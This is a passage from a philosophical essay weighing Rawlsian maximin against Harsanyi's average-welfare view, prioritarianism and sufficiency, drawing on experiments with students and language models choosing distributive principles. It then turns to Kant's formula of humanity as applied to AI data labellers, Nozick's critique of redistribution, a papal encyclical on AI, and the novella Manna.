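According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later conceded in *Justice as Fairness* that maximin alone can't justify the difference principle, because the third condition fails against a mixed rule that aims for a high average above a guaranteed minimum. A person who ends up at the bottom under that rule still has their basic liberties and a life they can accept, so there is no disaster to avoid and no special reason to look only at the worst case.

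So the maximin argument works against judging a society by its average with no safety net. It gives people behind the veil of ignorance a reason to insist on a safety net, but not a reason to make the worst off as well off as possible.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi used much the same thought experiment in the 1950s, well before Rawls's book, and reached a different answer. Suppose a chooser has a 1/n chance of being each of a society's n members. The chooser's expected welfare is then the society's average welfare, so a rational chooser who wants the highest expected welfare will pick the society with the highest average. Neuman (2026) draws the lesson in *Justice After Identity* that not knowing who you will be does not by itself give priority to the worst off, which requires further assumptions about risk.

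Harsanyi's chooser maximises average welfare, not average money, so the chooser will still favour a good deal of redistribution if extra money helps poor people more than rich people. It is hard to object that the chooser should be more cautious, because Harsanyi measured welfare by the gambles people would accept. If someone hates the risk of poverty, poverty already gets a low welfare score for them, and adding more caution would count the same fear twice.

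He also thought maximin was absurd in its own right. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. The same problem arises for societies. If one person in a society of a million has a welfare of 10 and the rest have 80, maximin implies that it would be better for everyone to have 11, although that change would lower the welfare of 999,999 people by 69 each and raise one person's by 1.

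Rawls's main answer was that the choosers don't know the probabilities, so they have no basis for treating every position as equally likely. But they lack this knowledge only because Rawls designed the veil that way. A veil has to stop people from favouring themselves, and it can do that without hiding the probabilities. Someone who knows that one person in a hundred will be poor, but not whether they will be that person, still can't favour themselves. Hiding the probabilities therefore needs some other justification. Even if they are hidden, the choosers don't have to use maximin, since they could also give some weight to the best outcome or to the ones in between. Harsanyi seems to have the stronger argument here.

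Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* takes a middle position. It keeps Harsanyi's framework but allows a rational person to give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities. One way to do this is to start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. For an even chance of 10 or 50, this gives 10 + (0.5)² × 40 = 20, which is between the maximin score of 10 and the expected value of 30. Applied to societies, such a rule counts everybody's welfare but gives more weight to people who are worse off than others. How much more depends on how cautious a person may reasonably be, which the veil of ignorance doesn't settle.

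### Rawls's other answers, and the mixed rule

One of Rawls's arguments that don't depend on probabilities concerns what he called the *strains of commitment*. The choosers will have to live by their agreement, so they can't in good faith accept a rule that they would resent or resist if they came out badly. This is a strong point against asking slaves to be content with a high average. It is much weaker against the mixed rule, because the minimum can be set with these strains in mind. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's proposal to set the floor at the lowest level that meets basic needs and keeps the strains from becoming excessive. If people at that level still couldn't accept the arrangement, the floor would be too low by this definition.

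Rawls put more weight on *reciprocity*. The difference principle doesn't allow the better off to gain at the expense of the worse off, but the mixed rule does, as long as nobody falls below the floor. Suppose the supply of labour grows and the lowest wages fall. Owners and middle-class consumers may benefit while the lowest-paid workers lose. Above the floor, the mixed rule depends only on the average, so it would permit this change if the average rose.

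Many people will find that unfair, but the choosers behind the veil care only about their own interests, so unfairness alone can't move them. Rawls had to show that they would have something to lose. He predicted that the mixed rule would produce a "discouraged and depressed underclass" that withdraws from politics and loses its self-respect, which anyone would want to avoid. This psychological claim could be wrong. The evidence offered is that the poorest citizens of existing welfare states take little part in politics, but many of them arguably live below any decent minimum. Their withdrawal doesn't show how people would behave if they had enough and merely stopped gaining.

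He also argued that people will always disagree about how high the floor should be, whereas the difference principle sets it exactly, at the highest level the economy can sustain. This seems right, but finding that level requires knowing how investment and work would respond to every possible tax, and economists disagree about those responses.

Robert Nozick's 1974 objection applies to every rule here. Under all of them, the assessment of a distribution depends on its pattern, not on how people came by what they have. If someone earned a fortune through free exchanges, he thought, the government has no right to take part of it to improve the pattern. People who accept this will reject the mixed rule along with maximin. Rawls would answer that what people can earn depends on laws and institutions, and that the original position is a way of choosing them.

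### The strongest complaint

Another defense of priority for the worst off doesn't rely on a gamble. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested in his 1979 essay "Equality" that we compare people pair by pair and look for the outcome least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object. He imagined a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel thought the disabled child's need was more urgent, even if the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. T. M. Scanlon developed a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and people object on their own behalf, not on the basis of everyone's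 combined welfare.

In Scanlon's best-known case, a technician called Jones is trapped in a television transmitter and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Their combined annoyance might outweigh his pain if there were enough of them. But no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so Scanlon would stop the broadcast.

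This reasoning often favours the worst off, but it isn't maximin. Suppose a change would raise one person from 10 to 10.1 and lower another from 12 to 10.5. Maximin favours the change because it raises the lowest level. Yet the second person would lose fifteen times as much as the first would gain, and starts out only slightly better off, so they seem to have the stronger complaint. Because this approach compares the size of losses as well as people's positions, it avoids some of maximin's implausible implications. In Harsanyi's spirit, we could still ask about gains to other people that are tiny for each person but enormous in total.

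Suppose a safety rule costs ten million people $30 a year each and saves one worker a year from losing a hand. Losing $30 is far less serious for anyone than losing a hand, so the rule passes the pairwise test, even though it costs $300 million a year in total. If the government adopted a thousand rules like it, they would prevent a thousand injuries a year, but each of the ten million people would pay $30,000 a year, which would leave many of them destitute. Every rule passes the test, yet together they give millions of people a very serious complaint.

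The obvious repair is to apply the test to all the rules together, which suits a standard for judging whole societies. And if the $300 million could instead save fifty hands in other workplaces, those fifty workers each have a complaint as strong as the first worker's. These replies deal with many practical cases, but they don't settle whether enough small losses can ever outweigh a big one. Every answer I know of conflicts with somebody's intuitions.

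### Priority, equality and enough

In his 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?", the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished the belief that inequality is bad in itself from the *priority view*, his name for prioritarianism. People tend to confuse the two. Parfit compared the priority view to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. In the same way, on this view, a poor person's claim to help comes from how badly their life is going, whether or not anyone else is rich.

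The distinction matters because of what Parfit called the *levelling-down objection*. If a disaster destroyed the extra wealth of the better off and helped nobody, inequality would fall, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to say that the disaster made things better in at least one way. Many people find this hard to believe. The priority view doesn't imply it, because on that view a loss to a rich person still makes things worse.

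Maximin also largely avoids the objection, because the disaster doesn't raise the lowest level of welfare. It ranks the two situations as equal, which is strange, but leximin ranks the situation after the disaster as worse.

An example from Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, shows the difference between maximin and equality. Two people share three items, which the first values at 45, 20 and 35 and the second at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person takes the third item, the second person takes the first item, and they throw the remaining one away, both end up with exactly 35. The maximin division gives them 45 and 65, so both do better than under equality, though the second does much better. However, levelling down may not seem implausible to everyone. In the experiments that Hosseini and Khanna used for comparison, people often put equal outcomes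 first, and some would discard an item to prevent envy.

The priority view also handles Harsanyi's million people sensibly, though it leaves open how much extra weight the worse off should get. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different objection in 2009. If a choice affects only one person, who may turn out to be either slightly or severely disabled, it seems reasonable to choose whatever gives them the best expected life. Under the priority view, a stranger choosing for them should be more cautious than that, even though nobody else's claims are at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve concluded that priority for the worse off has something to do with conflicts between people, which brings us back to complaints.

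The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that comparing people is a distraction. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to live, when there are only forty units. Dividing the medicine equally gives everyone four units, and they all die. Giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

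The case is also awkward for maximin if we measure welfare by units of medicine, because maximin then favors the equal division, where the lowest share is four rather than zero. If we measure welfare by whether people live, somebody dies either way, so the two divisions tie under maximin, while leximin favors saving the eight. Frankfurt's example therefore partly shows the risk of measuring welfare by the wrong thing.

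Frankfurt's view has two problems. It can tempt people to help those just below the line for having enough and ignore those furthest down. It also gives no reason to prefer a gain for someone who barely has enough over the same gain for a millionaire, since both are above the line. Frankfurt set the line fairly high, at the point where a person is reasonably content with what they have, which makes the second problem less severe but the line harder to find.

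### What groups of students chose

Rawls and Harsanyi both predicted what people would choose, and in the 1980s three political scientists started testing those predictions. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reported the early results. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) gave the full account, covering 98 experiments with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

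Each group had five students. They read about four principles: the highest floor, the highest average, the highest average above a guaranteed floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. After passing a test on these, students in the basic version practised alone, choosing principles and drawing slips from a bag to learn their income class. The table shows one set of incomes they considered. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the population shares for the experiment, and the averages are calculated from them.

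| Income class | Share of people | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
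| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

Rawls's principle, as the experimenters presented it, selects distribution 4, and Harsanyi's selects distribution 1. A guaranteed floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, where the lowest income is $1,000 lower than in distribution 4 and the average is $1,800 higher.

Finally, each group discussed the principles and tried to agree on one, in most versions by unanimous secret ballot. Their choice determined the kind of distribution they would be paid from, but they didn't know the actual incomes or their own place in the distribution. If they failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

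About 78 per cent of the 81 groups that chose a principle chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and one chose the highest floor. One student said they wanted to be rich but didn't want "the feeling that there are people hungry". Others worried that too high a floor would leave people with no reason to work. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, a little above the $10,000 that the researchers treated as a poverty line. In Poland it was about $19,700.

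The result is hard to reconcile with Rawls's prediction, but the stakes were small. Students received $1 for every $10,000 of income in the practice rounds, so landing in the bottom class cost them only 30 cents more under distribution 1 than under distribution 4. People may take risks with 30 cents that they wouldn't take with their lives. The researchers tried to allow for this by running some groups with much lower floors, and others in which students could lose part of a $40 credit, but even $40 is far less than a lifetime's income. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought the pattern made sense, and quoted the philosopher Richard Hare, who had compared the desire for a floor to buying fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but that doesn't mean they would give up nearly everything else to make the worst case slightly better.

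Some evidence fits Rawls better. Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli, in *Distributional Preferences in Larger Groups*, asked people online to choose between pairs of income distributions with seven or more members and incomes like those in the United States. Their subjects tended to pick the distribution that was better for the person at the bottom, which the researchers describe as consistent with maximin. A prioritarian would often make the same choice. An experiment can distinguish the two views only if the gain at the bottom is very small and the loss to everyone else is very large.

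### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. He suggested that one such principle might be that AI must work for the greatest benefit of the least well off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, then tried the method on 2,508 people in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023).

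Participants played a game in which four players harvested trees, some from rich fields and some from poor ones. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing their field.

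In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely than informed participants to choose to help the disadvantaged. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study, which was small, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest. If half of the informed participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did. People behind the veil were also more likely to keep that choice when, in the second study, the researchers offered participants a new field that gave them a selfish reason to switch. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 per cent of the people behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the informed participants.

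In the fifth study, the researchers showed only bar charts and called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil made no significant difference to what people chose. So part of the effect may come from reading the word "disadvantaged". The veil did affect choices in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were bots and that helping them would do nobody any good. Participants often mentioned fairness when explaining their choices, and this predicted what they chose much better than their attitudes to risk did, but they gave those explanations after choosing.

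The bigger limitation for the dispute between Rawls and his critics is that participants could only choose between helping the worst off and maximizing the total. They couldn't choose a guaranteed minimum with a high average above it, which most of the student groups had preferred in the earlier experiments. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such a principle. Their results show that uncertainty about one's own position can move people towards helping the worst off, but they can't show that people want maximin.

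### Language models in the choosers' place

Deck and colleagues reran the student experiment with groups of AI agents, each a language model instructed to behave like a college student. Of 33 groups running on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, 29 chose the highest average with a floor, one chose the highest average alone, none chose the highest floor, and three failed to agree. Of the 34 human groups used for comparison, 23 chose the highest average with a floor, one chose the highest average alone, one chose the highest floor, two chose a limit on the gap, and seven failed to agree.

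Deck and colleagues conclude that the AI groups agreed more readily. However, the seven human groups that failed to agree must be the Polish groups that, according to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, had to stop at their first deadlock. Every other group that needed a unanimous decision reached one. Among the groups that agreed, 85 per cent of the human groups and 97 per cent of the AI groups chose the floor with a high average, a smaller difference than when the groups that failed to agree are included.

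Other models behaved differently. With three Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose the highest floor and 15 chose a floor with a high average. With three American models from OpenAI and xAI, only four groups chose the highest floor. The language the agents worked in also mattered, with 30 of 34 groups agreeing on the floor with a high average in English but only 17 of 34 in Spanish, where 15 groups reached no agreement. The original experiment is famous enough that its outcome may have been in the models' training data. It would be unwise to treat these results as evidence about which principle is right, but they suggest that the choice of model could affect who benefits when AI systems divide things up.

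In other tests, models gave the worst off less weight. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to divide goods fairly. The models mostly favored divisions in which nobody would envy anybody else, and used maximin only to choose among those. When the researchers gave them a list of possible divisions instead, GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the most equal one, so a model's apparent principles can depend on how the question is asked.

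In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out what was in effect paid work to 12 recipients of differing ability. Most models favoured the most productive recipients, which produced severe inequality. Each model's score was equality multiplied by efficiency, and all 20 scored lower than a simple rule that always gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest. The recipients were smaller language models, so nobody's living standards were at stake. The equality part of the score also measured how evenly tasks were spread, not how the worst-off recipient fared.

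More recent models aren't obviously closer to people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments with those of 150 people who had imagined being pirates sharing out treasure. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, gave the same answer as the matching person about 61 per cent of the time. Unlike people, the models almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense. None of these studies compares a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone with one who doesn't know the chances, which is the comparison that matters most for Harsanyi's argument. Neuman proposes such a test, using invented groups so that models can't rely on familiar political opinions.

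### Which version holds up

Harsanyi's objection defeats maximin as a strict rule. None of the arguments here justifies asking a million people to give up most of what they have so that one person can gain almost nothing. The complaint model doesn't support maximin, since people who would lose a great deal have complaints too, and Rawls stopped relying on the gamble that was supposed to lead to it.

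The mixed rule does better, and most of the student groups liked it, but it has a version of the same problem. If the floor is absolute, lifting one person from just below it to just above it outweighs any gain to people slightly above it. If the floor isn't absolute, we need to know how much weight to give a shortfall. The rule also does not protect Rawls's low-paid workers, whose wages fall while the average rises, if they remain above the floor.

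A strong form of the priority view seems most defensible, with gains counting for much more at the bottom than in the middle or at the top, and a guaranteed floor as the main policy for putting it into practice. This keeps what is attractive in Rawls's argument, because people near the bottom always have a special claim, even once they have enough to get by. Other people's claims can still outweigh theirs. The drawback is that people who accept this view can still disagree about the weights, and so about how to judge a society where automation makes most people richer and the poorest somewhat poorer.

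In practice, the two sides may disagree less often than the examples suggest. Harsanyi's objection is strongest when the gains to others are enormous and the loss at the bottom is tiny. But the winners could also make up the loss most cheaply in those cases, if the government can tax them. A country that lets its poorest people lose while everyone else gains a great deal usually can't justify this by saying that helping them would have cost too much.

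## What treating people as ends requires of a society

Rules for ranking societies compare how much people have but leave out how others treated them. Kant's principle, which philosophers call the *formula of humanity*, is about that treatment. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

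Kant objected to treating people "merely" as means, and it is usually fine to use people in other ways, as a passenger uses a bus driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* discusses his example of wrongful use, in which a man borrows money on a promise he intends to break. Kant thought the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment or share the borrower's purpose.

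"Merely" could also describe an attitude. Derek Parfit discussed a rough definition on which we use people merely as a means if we regard them as tools and ignore their well-being and moral claims. He imagined a gangster who sees a barista this way but pays for his coffee. The gangster's attitude is ugly, but he does nothing wrong by buying the coffee. Kant's borrower wrongs the lender even if he cares enough about him not to ruin him. So a test of wrongful use probably has to cover people's actions as well as their attitudes.

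The ban on using people is also only half of the formula. Kant thought it was wrong to show contempt for another person, even without using that person for anything. This other half may matter more for automation. A firm that replaces its clerks with software no longer uses the clerks, so if it wrongs them, it does so in another way, perhaps by ignoring what happens to them next. AI companies, by contrast, still need the people who label their data.

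### Three tests applied to one job

Data labellers prepare the examples from which AI systems learn. They might draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, or separate violent text from harmless text. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV wrote that millions of people do this and similar work, often with disturbing material. He added that many are young people, mostly women, who work "under demanding conditions for minimal wages".

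He gave no pay figures. The best-known ones come from January 2023, when *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. These figures are from one project in 2021 and 2022, so they are limited evidence of pay across the trade in 2026, but they give an idea of the amounts involved.

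Suppose a contractor in a poor country pays a woman $2 an hour to sort violent text, and her best alternative pays $1.50. Whether the contractor uses her merely as a means depends partly on the test we apply.

Under the philosopher Onora O'Neill's *possible consent* test, people use someone merely as a means if she can't stop them by refusing. If the contractor explains the work and lets the woman quit, she has that power. If he advertises translation work and then hands her descriptions of child abuse, she never had a chance to refuse, because she didn't know what he was asking her to do. Threats also take away the power to refuse. But a passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger would fail the test too, which can't be right.

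The *actual consent* test depends on whether the woman agreed. Pauline Kleingeld's 2020 version requires the contractor to make the arrangement depend on her genuine consent, as a matter of principle. If he would have tricked her had she said no, he fails even though she willingly said yes. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a counterexample to tests of this kind, in which someone moves so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses him without his consent, but nobody would object.

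In one version of the *shared ends* test, the woman can't share the contractor's end if she can't rationally pursue it alongside an end of her own that she won't give up. She can easily share the end of producing correctly labelled text. But suppose the company wants her labels so that a model can take over her job, and she wants to keep the job. She can't rationally pursue both ends, so the company seems to use her merely as a means, even if it told her everything and she agreed. This looks too strict, because by the same reasoning a tennis player wrongs her opponent by trying to win. The test is supposed to count only the end that the use brings about directly, which might be just the labelled text, so the result can depend on how we describe the company's end.

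| The labeller's situation | Possible consent | Actual consent | Shared ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows what the work is and can leave | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The contractor lies about the material | Fails | Fails | Fails if she wants to avoid such material |
| She knows that her labels will train her replacement | Passes | Passes | May fail if she wants to keep the job |
| She knows what the work is, and takes it because nothing else pays as much | Passes | Passes | Passes |

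(The table assumes that the contractor would respect a refusal, except where he lies.)

None of the tests gives a reason to object to the $2 wage. If the labels are worth $12 an hour to the AI company, the woman gains 50 cents an hour over her next best job, while the company and the contractor divide $10 between them. Many people would call this exploitation. The encyclopedia describes a more extreme case, in which a rich man offers to pay for the schooling of a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and would be no worse off if she refused it. Some philosophers still think he treats her merely as a means, because he takes unfair advantage of her poverty. To make the same complaint about the contractor, we need a view about what pay would be fair, which we can't get from the worker's consent.

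It also matters whether a labeller knows what her work is for. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) wrote that we use people as means if they would refuse to deal with us on learning our purpose, even if they are happy with what they get. A labeller at the end of a chain of contractors may not know which company receives her work, or whether it goes into a chatbot or a weapon. Nozick doesn't require that she approve of every use, only that she gain enough to be willing to go ahead.

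The most she could earn elsewhere, $1.50, depends on schools, property law, trade rules and the other employers in the area, and the contractor didn't set it. So the complaint about her pay is partly a complaint about institutions.

### Rawls's step from persons to institutions

Rawls (1971) took this step in section 29 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he said he would interpret Kant freely. For Rawls, treating people as ends means at least treating them according to principles they would consent to in the original position. This makes possible consent a test for a society's basic rules. The labeller never agreed to the rules that set her alternatives and can't opt out of them, but we can ask whether she would have accepted them before knowing she would be a labeller.

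In the revised edition, Rawls wrote that a society that regards people as ends agrees to "forgo those gains which do not contribute to everyone's expectations". By expectations, he meant what people in a given position can look forward to over their whole lives. A society that regards people as means is willing to impose "still lower prospects of life" on those who are already less favoured so that others can have more.

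The word "everyone's" makes this stronger than a ban on gains that harm the poor, so a society can fail to regard people as ends without treating anyone as a means in Rawls's sense. Suppose that automation raises the richest group's income from 80 to 90 and changes nothing for anybody else. A society that regards people as ends would forgo this gain, because it doesn't contribute to everyone's expectations. But a society that accepted the gain wouldn't be treating anyone as a means, because nobody's prospects would fall. Nozick had a similar case, in which one person has either ten or eight and another has five either way. He thought that the difference principle would favour the eight, and he suspected that envy lay behind it.

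Rawls's statement about means is the more convincing of the two. If a society lowers the prospects of the poor in order to enrich others, it is fairly natural to say that it uses the poor. If others keep a windfall that took nothing from the poor, that may be unjust, but it is odd to say that the poor were used.

Rawls also thought that when a society openly asks the less favoured to accept less so that others can have more, it harms them beyond the loss of money. They learn from its institutions how little they count, and self-respect is hard to keep without the respect of others. He had the same worry when he predicted a discouraged underclass. Rawls offered no measurements, but the harm seems likely for the lifelong losses he had in mind, and less likely for sacrifices in an emergency.

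He used the same argument to derive a duty of mutual respect, which requires people to be willing to give reasons for their actions, especially when they overrule someone else's claims.

### Nozick's reply, and replies to Nozick

Nozick and Rawls started from much the same premise, that people are separate and have separate lives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. One person may sensibly put up with pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but it doesn't follow that one person should put up with pain to spare another. Rawls concluded that institutions need principles that all these separate people could agree to. Nozick concluded that nobody may use a person for the benefit of others without that person's consent, and he thought redistribution does this.

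Nozick wrote in the chapter *Distributive Justice* (1974) that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". If the state takes five hours' wages from someone each week, it is as if she worked five hours for other people's purposes. She could work less and pay less tax, but Nozick answered that the state still uses the threat of force to narrow her options. He also asked why the state may take money from somebody who works extra hours to buy a cinema ticket, when it may not take leisure from somebody who would rather watch the sunset. He concluded that redistribution makes other people "a part owner of you", because it gives them an enforceable claim on what you produce.

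His best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million people each pay 25 cents extra to see him play, and he ends the season with $250,000. Even if everyone started with a fair share, the fans' free choices have upset the pattern, and the state can restore it only by interfering repeatedly.

Nozick also used the language of ends and means against Rawls. Rawls had described the distribution of natural talents as, in some respects, a "collective asset", from which the lucky may benefit only in ways that help the unlucky. Nozick doubted that anyone who followed Kant could treat people's talents as resources for others. One could answer that Rawls treats only the talents as means, not the people who have them. But Nozick wondered what would be left of a person without any particular abilities or traits, and why it should comfort us that this remainder isn't treated as a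 means.

Some critics reject the idea that people own themselves so completely. *Self-Ownership, Freedom and Equality*, a review of Cohen's work in the London Review of Books, considers a government that requires some people, perhaps chosen by lot, to give a pint of blood each. This plainly violates self-ownership, but the reviewer thinks the government could be justified, and concludes that we don't have inviolable property rights in our bodies. Someone who agrees about the blood will find it hard to say that a tax is always wrong because it takes something from a person without consent. Nozick could deny that the government may take the blood, and some readers will agree with him.

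Others have separated Kant's principle from self-ownership. According to the political scientist Taylor, Cohen suggested that the two may be inconsistent, and Daniel Attas and George Brenkert argued that we fail to respect our own humanity if we regard ourselves as property. Taylor himself defends self-ownership on Kantian grounds, so the matter isn't settled. Cohen's case of the person who keeps the light out of her eyes also bears on taxation. If we can use people without their consent and without wronging them, then the lack of each taxpayer's consent doesn't show that a tax treats anyone merely as a means.

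The argument from separate lives has a further gap. The fact that people are separate may imply that nobody has a self-interested reason to sacrifice herself for others. But Nozick needed the stronger claim that it is wrong to impose any such sacrifice on her, and that claim requires its own defence.

The comparison with forced labour also works best for wages. If a person's income comes from owning machines that do the work, a tax on it doesn't obviously take hours of labour from her. Nozick objected to seizing profits too, but that objection depends more on whether she is entitled to the machines and everything they earn. He also allowed redistribution that corrects past injustices. He considered making the worst-off group as well off as possible as a rough way to compensate the likely victims, though he said this example might be implausible. According to Salsman, he later amended his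 view of taxation as forced labour and endorsed inheritance taxes.

Nozick was right that redistribution takes from people who may not agree to it, so the state owes them an explanation, as it does the poor. But a taxpayer who keeps her vote, her choice of job and most of her income is in a very different position from a forced labourer. The state seems to be requiring her to contribute rather than treating her as a tool.

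### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the place of work

Leo XIV's encyclical connects the idea that people are ends with the idea of judging a society by its least fortunate members. In paragraph 51, he criticizes the view that people must earn or justify their worth. That view gives greater value to "those who are more efficient or effective" and makes people a means of achieving results. His language is close to Kant's, but he bases human dignity on God's love, so dignity doesn't depend on any ability. That makes it easier to include people with severe disabilities, whom Rawls left to principles other than the difference principle.

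In paragraph 77, he wrote that the way we treat "the least among us" is the measure of our relationship with God and with other people. He also judged a social order by whether it allows everyone, "particularly the weakest", to live a truly dignified life. In paragraph 78, he named the people he had in mind, including the poor, migrants, refugees and victims of violence. His standard is closer to a high minimum for everyone, with priority for the people furthest from it. It differs from maximin because he never suggested that gains to other people count for nothing.

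If people's worth doesn't depend on what they produce, then those who produce least have the same claim to a decent life as anyone else. They are also the people a society would neglect first if it secretly valued people by their output. So their situation is good evidence of whether the society really believes that people's worth doesn't depend on what they produce.

Paragraph 67 applies an old Catholic principle, that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data. Leo XIV accepted private property and did not call for common ownership, but he ranked property below this principle. He objected to a few people holding these new goods "without adequate forms of sharing and access". People can have access to something without owning it. A free chatbot, for example, gives the data labeller access to what she helped to build,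 but no part of the profit.

He also rejected the idea that an economy should first produce wealth by whatever means and leave politicians to distribute it afterwards. He wrote that justice concerns every phase of economic activity, from obtaining resources to consumption. On this view, a rich country that supported its own poor generously with profits from badly paid data labelling abroad would still be acting unjustly. Rawls's difference principle does not cover this injustice because it leaves out people abroad.

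The encyclical's position on work is easier to object to. Leo XIV accepted that the poor may sometimes need financial help in emergencies, but he wanted everyone to be able to live with dignity through their own work. He wrote that protecting employment "must remain the general rule", and that access to work for all should be a high priority. This assumes that paid work will remain normal. If machines come to do most of what employers now pay for, a policy of protecting jobs will either fail or keep people busy with tasks that nobody needs. The position is also in tension with paragraph 51, because if people don't have to earn their worth, it isn't clear why they should have to earn their living when there is enough for everyone.

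Work gives people more than money. Leo XIV mentioned responsibility, daily tasks and a way to contribute, and warned that a rich society with few jobs could leave many people in forced inactivity. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026) argues that Kant's philosophy can account for the value of being a means as well as the danger of being merely a means. Most people want to be useful to somebody. A translator whose clients all switch to AI loses that way of being useful, even if the state replaces her whole income.

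But people can be useful without a wage, by looking after a parent or coaching a football team, for example. So the answer supports giving everyone some way to contribute, not protecting paid jobs in particular. Leo XIV partly saw the problem. He wrote that where work diminishes or changes radically, we must rethink its connection to citizenship, and he called for redistribution and "new rights of access to essential goods". He said much less about what those rights would contain. His emphasis on jobs makes sense while most households still live on wages, but it would be a poor guide to an economy that needed few workers.

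### Housed, fed and confined

The American writer Marshall Brain described such an economy in his novella *Manna*. Robots have taken over most jobs in the United States, and the government has stopped paying benefits in cash because it is cheaper not to give people choices. It houses recipients in windowless brown blocks called Terrafoam, where two people share a room of five feet by ten. Robots keep the buildings spotless and serve acceptable food in fifteen-minute shifts. Residents can go for walks, but if they go too far, robots politely tell them to turn round. Anyone who refuses gets an injection and wakes up back in bed.

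Nobody in Terrafoam works for the owners of the robots. The narrator's roommate, Burt, says that the rich have "no need for us anymore". Kant's ban on using people merely as a means hardly applies here, because nobody uses the residents for anything. But his formula also requires treating people as ends, and the government fails to do this. It keeps the residents alive at the lowest possible cost and pays no attention to what they might want to do with their lives.

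Terrafoam does fairly well if judged only by food and shelter. Burt points out that billions of people used to live on a dollar or two a day, and many of them would have been glad of three meals and a clean bed. A government that defined its minimum standard by calories and square feet could say everyone had met it. Rawls would reject Terrafoam because its residents have lost their basic liberties. It would also fail his difference principle, since the owners could afford to provide much more.

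In Brain's version of Australia, people share what the machines produce and choose how to live. The contrast with Terrafoam begins before the narrator leaves it, when two visitors ask his permission even to explain their offer. Rawls drew a similar contrast in his preface to the revised edition, between a welfare state, which helps people once they have too little, and a property-owning democracy, which spreads productive wealth from the start so that citizens can "manage their own affairs". Terrafoam is a welfare state without the liberties that real ones protect, and Australia is closer to a property-owning democracy.

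The story doesn't fully separate the two ideas, because Australians have both more goods and more freedom. We can separate them by imagining a Terrafoam with windows, large private rooms and excellent food, but the same robots at the boundary. The least fortunate would be better off by any measure based on consumption, but just as confined. The reverse is also possible. A cooperative of data labellers could tell its members everything, let them vote on each contract and divide the income equally, and still pay them $2 an hour because no buyer offers more.

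### Four observable tests

*Manna* is fiction, and no real government says that it regards people as mere means. To compare real societies, we need signs that an outsider can check, and the arguments so far suggest four.

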